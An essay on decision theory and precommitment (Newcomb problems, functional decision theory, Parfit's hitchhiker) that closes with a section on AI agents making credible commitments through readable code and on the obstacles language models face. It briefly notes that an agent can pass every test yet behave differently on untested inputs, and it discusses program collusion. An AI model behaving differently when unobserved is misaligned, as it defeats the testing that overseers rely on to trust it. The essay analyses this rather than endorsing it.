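Verbeek holds that whether a plan is rational depends on the reasons for the planned act, but that there can also be reasons for settling the matter in advance. He contrasts this with the view that only the reasons for the act count. His modern Ulysses decides early because he doesn't trust the judgement he will make outside the bar. Mark has no such reason to distrust his older self, so he shouldn't commit himself to avoiding girls.

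Eve is more like Mark in that she expects to judge the value of piece 1,000,001 correctly when she gets there. She plans because she needs to coordinate a long series of choices, and Verbeek counts coordination among the purposes of plans. This explains why she should make the plan. It is harder to explain why she should keep to it at piece 1,000,001, when eating one more piece won't change what she does later. Supporters of time-slice rationality deny that an earlier plan gives her any reason to.

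### Updateless and functional decision theory

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by the credences she had before she observed anything. A policy assigns an act to each thing she might observe. Much of the discussion of this theory is on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), calls Meacham's rule the closest academic relative of updateless theory and thinks the two give the same advice, apart from differences over how to evaluate hypothetical choices. Like cohesive theory, updateless theory doesn't require the agent to have done anything beforehand. It should also let Eve stop, if she may choose a policy that is nearly as good as any other.

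Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other things in the world can also depend on. They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. Anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other's answer changing too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship *subjunctive dependence*.

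An agent who follows their theory evaluates her options in three steps:

1. She supposes that her decision procedure gives a certain output for the observations she has made.
2. She changes everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it, and leaves everything else as it is.
3. She works out how good the result would be, does the same for every other possible output, and chooses the best.

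In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of a functional decision theorist's decision procedure, so she values the two choices as an evidential decision theorist does and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists don't need to bind themselves, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act. They list Meacham and Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas earlier.

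Functional decision theory differs from the evidential version of cohesive theory when a correlation has nothing to do with the agent's decision procedure. In a traditional example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking is a sign that one doesn't have the lesion, so on a simple evidential calculation one shouldn't smoke. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning this example, which requires people to be unsure of their own desires.

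They prefer a case of blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter
- there are termites, and she won't pay

After reading the letter, an evidential decision theorist pays, because paying means her house has no termites. A functional decision theorist refuses, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on her decision.

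The evidential version of cohesive theory gives the right answer here too. Suppose the rumour has a 1% chance of being true. A homeowner whose strategy is to refuse loses $10,000 on average, all from termites. One whose strategy is to pay loses $990 more, because she gets the letter and pays whenever there are no termites. So an agent can avoid this loss by evaluating strategies from the start, without the idea of subjunctive dependence.

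Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply their theory to Satan's Apple, and its advice to Eve seems to depend on whether her procedure's outputs for different pieces are linked. Their formula considers one observation at a time. When Satan offers Eve piece 37, she would compare what happens if her procedure outputs "accept" for that piece with what happens if it outputs "refuse". If this output doesn't affect those for the other pieces, accepting is better, so she will accept every piece, as she does on standard theory. If the outputs for all the pieces must match, because her reasoning is the same each time, she will refuse them all and get nothing.

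However, they prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies. They say in a footnote that this makes no difference to the cases in their paper, but it would matter for Eve, who could then choose a policy of stopping.

### Supposing the impossible

Deciding what depends on what is a serious problem for functional decision theory. If a procedure gives a certain output for an input, it does so by mathematical necessity. An agent who considers a different output is therefore supposing something impossible, like asking what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow from such a supposition, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They point out, though, that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be necessarily false.

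Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If mathematical suppositions work that way, then supposing that functional decision theory recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose she is the *kind of agent* who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible. This would bring the theory closer to Meacham's, in which an agent supposes that she follows a certain strategy.

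MacAskill objects that many predictors wouldn't need to represent the agent's procedure. Suppose Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. Her prediction then seems to be only statistically correlated with the agent's choice. Functional decision theorists ignore such correlations, so they would take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. The 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be right given that the agent and the predictor depend on the same procedure. That may be true, but it doesn't cover predictors who work in other ways.

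Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So it recommends having them, even though he already exists and they would make him miserable. The causal version of cohesive theory wouldn't recommend this, because his strategy can't influence what his father did.

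### The drinker

Meacham admits that his own rules yield strange advice for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, staying at home is worth 0 to her, going to the bar without drinking 5, and going and drinking −50. If she is 80% confident that she will drink if she goes, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−50) = −39, so under standard theory she should stay at home.

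Under cohesive theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory leaves out the chance that she will drink once she is there.

People who expect to lapse need advice, just as people who can't bind themselves do, so it isn't enough to reply that the theory is meant for agents who will follow it. Another possible repair is to count only the strategies the agent expects to carry out. The drinker would then stay at home, and Eve could still stop eating if she was confident that she would follow the rule. But if she expected to take every piece whatever she decided now, the rule wouldn't help her.

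Bratman's account is better suited to the drinker. As Verbeek explains it, an agent must be able to carry out her plans, given what she believes about her abilities. If the drinker believes she can't resist drinking at the bar, she shouldn't plan to go there and abstain.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Functional decision theorists accept some large losses. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if published. She can run a computer program that will publish it unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

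Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Someone who pays will always receive a threat and lose $1,000. Someone who refuses will lose $1,000,000 when the blackmailer makes a mistake, which is $900 on average. So a functional decision theorist refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

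Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He imagines someone who could escape ruin with a single payment of $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. People who refuse to pay rarely receive such threats, but this person has already received one and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that he can't prove this to someone who doesn't share his judgement.

### The bomb

In MacAskill's main counterexample, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted "right" and had therefore put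 a bomb in the left box. The agent is the only person left in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else or earn her a reputation.

According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells her to take the left box. If her procedure had output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and she would have saved $100.

A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent can plan to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when she sees a bomb. Updateless theory recommends this plan, and by following it she almost always saves $100 and never burns. The commenter grants that another version of the case does count against the theory, at least when applied to humans.

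Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor consider what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. He also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. In a version with his predictor and MacAskill's $100, an agent who would take the left box on seeing a bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while one who would take the right box is almost certain to lose $100. Before looking, nearly everyone would choose the tiny risk, since people accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save money. So an agent who could bind herself in time would commit to taking the left box, and the evidential version of cohesive theory requires her to take it even when she can see the bomb.

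MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what she would get from each option should choose the option with the highest utility. Taking the left box violates this principle, as does taking only the full box, or only the empty one, when both boxes are transparent.

Eve also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she stops taking pieces. If she is certain what she will do about all the other pieces, she is certain to get more by taking piece 1,000,001 than by refusing it, so the principle requires her to take it. The same is true of every other piece, so no rule can satisfy the principle in each of her decisions and also keep her in the Garden. Anyone who wants to save Eve without binding her must therefore accept some violations of the principle and explain why a violation that leads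 to burning to death is unacceptable.

The size of the loss is an obvious difference, since Eve gives up a tiny piece of apple to save the Garden. But cohesive and updateless theory don't limit how much an agent may have to give up when she acts. What they require depends only on how likely she was to end up in that position and how bad it would be.

### Judging choices by the prior

Demski argues that taking the left box is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill's description includes an error rate, which implies that the agent could have found no bomb. Demski thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind some reliable process for putting agents into it. One can then judge a theory by how well its followers do across the whole process. By this standard, people who would take the left box do very well, since almost none of them ever see a bomb.

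Demski accepts that, in a sense, this changes the problem. The agent wants to know what to do now that she can see the bomb, and telling her that her strategy had excellent prospects doesn't answer that. Meacham objected to the Binding Principle on similar grounds, saying that success in a different decision problem doesn't excuse a bad result in the original one. Someone who accepts his objection on Eve's behalf should be reluctant to excuse burning to death by citing the cases without a bomb. On Meacham's view, both Eve's ruin and the agent's death count against the theories that lead to them, and one has to decide which counts more.

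Yudkowsky and Soares argue more directly that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to act as though one had precommitted. But a causal decision theorist precommits because she thinks it will influence the prediction. Once the bomb is in front of her, acting as though she had precommitted affects only whether she burns. Functional decision theorists reply that she should consider everything that depends on her decision procedure, including the prediction, but this assumes the part of their theory that causal decision theorists reject.

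### Commitment without rationality

Schmied proposes keeping the advice but no longer calling it rational. He imagines an agent making a "great commitment", a resolution to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made it will refuse to pay blackmailers. She will also pay a driver who rescued her from the desert only because he predicted that she would pay him once they reached the city. In Schmied's version of the bomb case, she will take the left box, although she knows that doing so is irrational. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, while *commitment theory* studies which irrational choices people should make their future selves carry out.

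This makes the advice about the bomb easier to accept, because one can say that burning to death can result from a commitment worth making without calling it the rational choice. Schmied compares the commitment to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which can get a person out of bed even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. He admits that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in a matter of life and death is an empirical question. This also isn't his preferred view, because he thinks that the advice of functional decision theory is closer to being correct as it stands and that one can't avoid the metaphysical questions it raises.

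Schmied describes the commitment as good by definition, which seems too strong. One of his readers points out that an agent, judging by her present standards, has reason to commit herself only with respect to things she learns later. A causal decision theorist, for example, has no reason to commit herself to one-boxing against a predictor who made the prediction before she was born. Schmied replies to this kind of worry in a note, saying that humans needn't be concerned because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for it to matter. That is a claim about the actual world, so the commitment isn't good by definition.

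The proposal also does little to help an agent who can't commit. If the great commitment fixes what Eve will do at piece 1,000,001, it is a way of binding herself, and Arntzenius and colleagues already agree that she should use it if she can. If it leaves her free to take the piece, Schmied's own account implies that taking it is rational.

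## Should acts or dispositions be judged by their results?

Someone who makes Schmied's great commitment will sometimes act irrationally by her own standards, yet she may do better overall than someone who never does. Whether that counts against standard theory depends on whether we judge acts or dispositions. By the *act standard*, a theory is good if each act it approves is the best one available, given what the agent can still affect. By the *disposition standard*, a theory is good if people disposed to follow it fare best. The two standards usually agree, but can conflict when other people treat someone according to what they expect her to do.

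### The hitchhiker in the desert

Parfit describes a man whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The only driver nearby will take him home for a reward. The man can't pay until he gets there, and he can't lie convincingly. Greene (2013) adds numbers to the case in *Rationality and Success*. The reward is $1,000, and the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the man. The driver has a 90% chance of rescuing him if he is someone who would pay, and a 10% chance if he isn't. The man cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he can't bind himself to pay, and the driver can't punish him if he refuses.

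On average, these are the results:

- Someone who would pay: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100
- Someone who wouldn't pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Once the man is home, paying costs him $1,000 and gets him nothing, so by the act standard a good theory recommends keeping the money. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend this, because he already knows that the driver has rescued him, just as the agent with transparent boxes knows what they contain. By the disposition standard, a theory that recommends paying is better by $799,100.

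Parfit supposed that the driver can detect what the man believes he will do. In similar cases, Gauthier and the philosopher John Broome supposed that others can detect dispositions or intentions. Greene argues that only the prediction matters. Even if the man sincerely intends to pay, he might change his mind at home, and a driver who foresees this will leave him in the desert.

If the man could bind himself to pay, he would probably get home, so Arntzenius and colleagues would blame his inability to bind himself. Greene replies that great charm would save him too, since he could persuade the driver to take him whatever she predicted, but nobody would blame his lack of charm for leaving him stranded. Greene also denies that the driver rewards irrationality, because she doesn't care why he would pay. If he would feel so guilty about cheating her that keeping the money would leave him worse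 off, paying would be rational under standard theory, and she would be just as willing to rescue him.

### From useful dispositions to rational acts

Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even for people who care only about their own interests. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People gain from agreements in which each bears a cost to give the others a larger benefit.
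2. Others will exclude anyone they expect to break her promises whenever it pays.
3. Most people are too easy to read to fake trustworthiness.
4. So it is in a person's interests to be trustworthy.
5. An act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have.
6. So it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for her.

A supporter of standard theory can accept the first four steps and agree that people should become trustworthy if they can. Parfit argues against the fifth step in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

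Parfit imagines sharing a desert island with someone who always carries out his threats, and who plans to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. To stay free, Parfit turns himself into someone who ignores all threats. The other man can see this, so he has no reason to threaten him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on a useful disposition, Parfit should refuse, even though he will die.

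Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. On this view, Parfit may hand over the coconut if becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out to be a mistake. But suppose the disposition saved Parfit's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring it did make his life go better, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die, even though giving up the coconut would soon set him free.

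Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is in one's interests. On this view, Parfit can rationally give up the coconut, but the hitchhiker can also rationally keep his $1,000, because his willingness to pay was useful in the desert and only costs him money once he is home. Parfit concedes that the argument might still work when someone has to keep one agreement while negotiating another, but it doesn't cover promises they could break quickly and secretly.

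Gauthier later required that carrying out a plan leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. This condition has a different drawback. In an example from Greene, a predictor decides whether to put $1,000,000 in a box that the agent can see into. If he expects her to refuse a separate $1,000 *whatever the box contains*, he tosses a fair coin and fills the box if it lands heads. Otherwise he leaves it empty. Someone who would always refuse gets $500,000 on average. Someone who follows Gauthier's condition would take the $1,000 if she found the box empty, because refusing would leave her worse off than if she had never planned to refuse. The predictor foresees this and never tosses the coin, so she gets only $1,000.

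Parfit also returns to the man who takes a drug so that a robber can't threaten him into opening his safe. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber saw him take the drug and knows that threats are useless. Gauthier's principle implies that the acts are rational because they result from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

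Gauthier argued that the acts a rational policy requires can't be irrational. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. That seems right in the drug case. It is less obvious in the desert case, where the driver cares about the payment itself, and where nobody who would refuse to pay could get home if her predictions were infallible. But the rescue is over by the time the payment is due, so paying doesn't bring it about, and a causal decision theorist can treat the payment as a side effect too.

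Gauthier once argued that standard theory supports his own, because it implies that people should adopt his view if they would benefit from believing it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories are incompatible, so if standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, and if standard theory is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter. Parfit adds that a belief can be useful but false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally.

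In the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's story to argue against the view that people should act on whatever dispositions they would like to have. Yudkowsky had written that a two-boxer envies a one-boxer's choice. Chappell replies that the two-boxer envies only the one-boxer's disposition, and that ideally she would have it when the predictor examines her and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

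### Testing theories instead of acts

Parfit's examples leave open whether a *theory* should be judged by how its followers fare. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene argues that it should. One experiment is to vary the agent's act and hold fixed everything the act can't influence. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes then gets her $1,000 more than taking one. Another is to vary the theory she follows, which also varies the prediction. Theories that recommend one-boxing then do better, even when the boxes are transparent. Greene thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are really disagreeing about which experiment to run.

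He prefers to test theories because it is odd to think of rationality as a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we would expect the more rational one to do better.

Success, for Greene, is the average payout over many imagined repetitions of a situation, measured by whatever the agent values. He accepts only situations that meet these conditions:

- The agent's credences match the actual chances, so that she doesn't do badly because of false beliefs.
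- She has no limits on how much she can calculate.
- Her rewards and punishments don't depend on which decision theory she uses *as such*. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, that doesn't count against the theory, just as a flu treatment isn't ineffective because someone poisons the patients who receive it.

Several replies to Chappell's post similarly set aside cases in which someone rewards or punishes an agent for how she reasons, and count only cases in which the reward or punishment depends on what she would do.

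Greene also starts each experiment at the time when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made his prediction before she was born, nothing she adopts can influence it, and comparing one-boxers with two-boxers tests whatever caused them to be one or the other. The one-boxers' wealth in Meacham's version of the problem is therefore no evidence about their rationality. This is a substantial concession to causal decision theorists that an evidential decision theorist would have no reason to make.

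In the Damascus case, no theory is likely to save the man, so the test doesn't favour any of them. But if he can pay $1 to have his city decided by a coin toss that Death can't predict, the test favours a theory on which he should pay.

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every situation that meets his conditions. He therefore defines the rational act in a situation as one recommended by a theory that does best in that situation. On its own, this definition makes it too easy to construct a theory that does best. For example, one could take standard theory, add an instruction to pay drivers who rescue people from deserts, and get a theory that does better in the desert.

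His dissertation describes a stricter comparison, in which one theory beats another if its followers do better in some situations and worse in none. In his example, taken from Hume, one farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if she predicts that he will help in return. By the time her crops are ripe, he has nothing to gain from helping, so under standard theory he should not help. A theory that differed from standard theory only in requiring him to help here would seem to beat it, no matter how often such situations arise.

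Greene argues that a demon who kills everyone who returns a neighbour's help wouldn't spoil this, because the farmer has accurate beliefs and would know about the demon. He would no longer have any reason to plan on helping, so the theory he follows wouldn't require him to help.

### Newcomb's Revenge

That answer doesn't work if the demon rewards people for what they would do in a *different* situation. Schwarz describes such a case, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent may again take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. This time the demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the demon found that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if the demon found that she would take only the opaque one.

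Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nothing rewards them for leaving the $1,000 behind. If the predictions are always right, these are the payoffs:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

No disposition gets an agent the million in both situations, because the one that gets it in one situation loses it in the other. If she is equally likely to face either, one-boxers average $500,500 and two-boxers $501,000. One-boxers do better only if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the cases. Followers of functional decision theory are one-boxers, so this condition also limits the claim that they generally do better than followers of standard theory.

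Schwarz thinks Newcomb's Revenge is no more unfair than the original Newcomb problem, in which the demon in effect gives a million dollars to anyone disposed to one-box. Newcomb's Revenge also seems to meet Greene's conditions, because the demon responds to what the agent would do, not to her theory or reasons.

Newcomb's problem differs from Newcomb's Revenge, though, because its prize depends on what the agent would do in the situation she is actually in. Limiting the contest to cases like that would exclude Newcomb's Revenge, but it would also exclude many of the ordinary rewards of being trustworthy, since people often judge others by what they would do in other situations. For example, an employer may hire someone because she would return a lost wallet, even if the job gives her no chance to find one.

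### How common are rewards for trustworthiness?

A reader of Schwarz's post replied in 2023 that the two kinds of case aren't equally likely. People constantly decide whether to trust others by assessing their character, and these decisions can have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Demons who take revenge on one-boxers are rare. So in practice, the reader claims, being trustworthy reliably benefits people.

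Greene also thinks such situations are common. He mentions getting tenure, marrying, and applying for parole or a security clearance, which all seem to involve predictions of a person's later behaviour. People can even face such situations alone, when they predict their own behaviour. For example, someone who can't bring himself to run his usual four laps may promise himself to stop after three. If he predicts that he will feel like running the fourth, the promise won't motivate him, and he will stay at home.

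According to Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection with the same title, José Luis Bermúdez argues in the collection that an ideal agent can't face a Newcomb problem, while another contributor, Robert Grafstein, seems to think the world is full of them.

A further comment on Schwarz's post points out that these problems look common only if people care about nothing except money, pleasure or time in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other. If the hitchhiker cares enough about keeping his word, he prefers to pay, and standard theory recommends it. A commenter on Chappell's post similarly suggests replacing one-off games with repeated ones, or adding observers who may deal with the player later. In such a game, a good reputation can easily be worth more than $1,000, and standard theory already recommends honesty.

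So showing that trustworthy people prosper isn't enough. One would need to find cases in which keeping faith is worse for the person when the time comes, even after counting guilt, reputation and future dealings. One would then have to compare people who would keep faith in those cases with people who wouldn't but who have similar wealth, ability and luck.

One would also need to know how well others predict such behaviour and how much is at stake. Greene calculates that, with the amounts in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers come out ahead if the predictor is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold rises to roughly two-thirds if each extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have. Predictions must also be more accurate when the benefit is smaller. If the ride home were worth only $1,500 to the hitchhiker, someone who paid would gain $500 from it and someone who didn't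 would gain $1,500. Payers would then do better only if the driver was more than three times as likely to rescue them as someone who wouldn't pay.

Finally, one would have to count the rewards for the opposite disposition. Outside thought experiments about demons, a firm might look for negotiators who will break their word when it pays, and a criminal might choose partners who would cheat an outsider. Such offers could matter more, even if they are less common, because they could be larger. The reader's claim may well be true of most people's lives, but neither the comment nor Greene's list of examples measures any of this.

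### What can a performance test still show?

Even when we specify how often each situation arises, people can dispute whom it is fair to compare within a single situation. Wells and Ahmed, for example, disagree about the opportunities of Newcomb players. As Spencer explains, Ahmed would compare players with the same *evidential* opportunities. A person has an evidential opportunity to get a prize if her confidence that she will get it depends on what she intends to do.

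Spencer doubts that equal opportunities in the evidential sense are really equal. One could give poor people the evidential opportunity to become rich just by convincing them that hard work would make them rich, even if it wouldn't.

He changes one detail of the Frustrater's game to make it fair by both causal and evidential standards. If the Frustrater expects the agent to take the $40 envelope, it now tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets the whole $100, instead of putting $50 in each. Everyone could therefore have won $100, including people who take the envelope. Causal decision theorists still take a box and usually get nothing, although they now have the same opportunities as the people who leave with $40.

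This is a better test than Newcomb's problem, but it shows only that causal decision theorists do worse in this game. Other games have different winners, as Weatherson pointed out. An overall ranking requires weighting the different cases, and the choice of weights can change the winner. In a desert where drivers rescued everyone, people who didn't pay would end up $1,000 richer than people who did.

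Once the weights are fixed, the disposition standard gives a definite answer to a practical question, such as what the school that trained Eve's advisers should have taught. An agent who can neither bind herself nor change her dispositions gets the answer too late to use it. The answer can still count for or against the theory she follows, but only if, contrary to Parfit's view, the rewards of a disposition bear on the rationality of the acts it produces.

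The act standard needs no weights, because it compares the acts available in one decision at a time. But when it measures an act by what the agent can still affect, it uses almost the same criterion as causal decision theory, so the theory unsurprisingly passes. Greene points out that someone who cares only about the effects of single acts has nothing to explain in Satan's Apple, and should grant that rational agents can come to ruin. He suspects that Arntzenius and colleagues are somewhat drawn to judging theories by how their followers fare, since otherwise they wouldn't have tried to blame Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself.

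## Does the excuse hold for AI agents that cannot commit credibly?

An agent can fail to commit in two ways. It may be unable to fix what it will do later, or it may be able to do so but unable to convince anyone else that it has. The defence by Arntzenius and colleagues concerns agents who, like Eve, can't fix their later acts. Parfit's hitchhiker also needs the driver to believe him. Secretly binding himself to pay would cost him $1,000 whenever she rescued him, without making her more likely to do so.

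Software could in principle solve both problems. Someone who hands a decision to a program she can't later change has fixed her choice. Other people or programs can then read the code before they decide how to respond.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
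| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get nothing. Committing unconditionally to cooperate wouldn't help either of them, because the other would defect and get 3. Each player needs a commitment that depends on what the other has committed to.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs can make such commitments. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

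Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so that player gets 0 or −1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other's program to defect regardless can't do better than defect.

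If a player expects the other player to submit Tennenholtz's program, standard decision theory supports submitting it too. But submitting it is a way for her to bind herself, because the program doesn't follow causal decision theory. If it read the other program's text and then chose the move with the higher payoff, it would defect every time, and other players would have no reason to cooperate with it.

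But the program is very fragile. If two programs' texts differ by only a space or a variable name, they defect against each other even though their logic is the same.

Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

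It is less obvious what DupocBot does when it meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
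2. If this statement had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2.
4. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can therefore prove the statement itself, provided the maximum length is large enough.

Both copies find the proof and cooperate. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs whose text is quite different from its own, including one that always cooperates. Against that program it gets a payoff of 2, when defecting would have got it 3. Supporters of standard theory object to this kind of sacrifice.

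Programs that can search for proofs about each other don't always both cooperate. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates and gets −1. For some other pairs the outcome is still unknown, because a program may need to prove that another program's search will fail, and that proof could be too long for it to find.

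Program equilibria needn't be fair either. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, programs that read each other can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure by itself. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, with each defecting if the other's text changes. The first player would then average 0.5 and the second 2.5. Both do better than they would by defecting, but each would prefer to be the one getting 2.5.

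### When the code is partly hidden

These results assume that each program can read the whole of the other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider the case where it can't. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if she could replace any program she might submit with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, programs that always make a definite choice can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

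In this setting both players are committed, since neither program can change once the game begins. They lose because neither player can see what the other's program will do.

To find out how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues simulated games among eight short programs. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the eight, and cooperated only if the opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that these probabilities removed, from 0 to 1.

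When programs required 80% confidence and got their information from their opponents' behaviour, no equilibrium had any cooperation at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and it was the outcome in every simulated population where higher-scoring programs spread. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of only 0.14, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

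The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, so they provide little evidence about real systems. The theorem is more general and also applies when someone tests an agent without seeing how it works, because an agent that behaves well on every test may behave differently on untested inputs.

### Obstacles for language models

Language-model agents are much harder to bind to a commitment than short programs, partly because their operators can change them. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a little more training can alter it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment in which researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 for 70 more steps. In 20 attempts before this training, the model never said that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational, but it said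 so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. Others therefore have little reason to trust an agent's promise if its operator can retrain or replace the agent before it has to keep the promise.

Models also receive instructions that their counterparts can't see. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical compression of that model, surrounding software and instructions. An agent can know that its counterpart runs on a familiar model without knowing the counterpart's software or instructions.

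DiGiovanni worries about "fake commitments", in which people expect the benefits of commitment although they could still decide otherwise. A language model that writes in its reasoning that it will keep a bargain has only formed an intention of this sort. It may also not know about the bargain later, if the operator starts a new session or the conversation grows longer than the model can take into account.

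Finally, the other side usually can't inspect the model. Duclaux and colleagues note that others may be able to query a deployed model but not see its weights, or may know only which company or family of models it comes from. Even with the weights, nobody can yet work out what a large model will do by reading them, the way one can by reading Tennenholtz's program.

A language model can get around some of these obstacles by writing a short program that plays for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can do this. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every other name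 in the code scrambled as well.

Readers this accurate could be good enough to make commitments pay. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that the other player cooperates if it judges from a program's code that the program will cooperate, and that this judgement is right with probability *q*. The two simplest programs are then worth:

- Always cooperate: q × 2 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 3q − 1
- Always defect: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 3q

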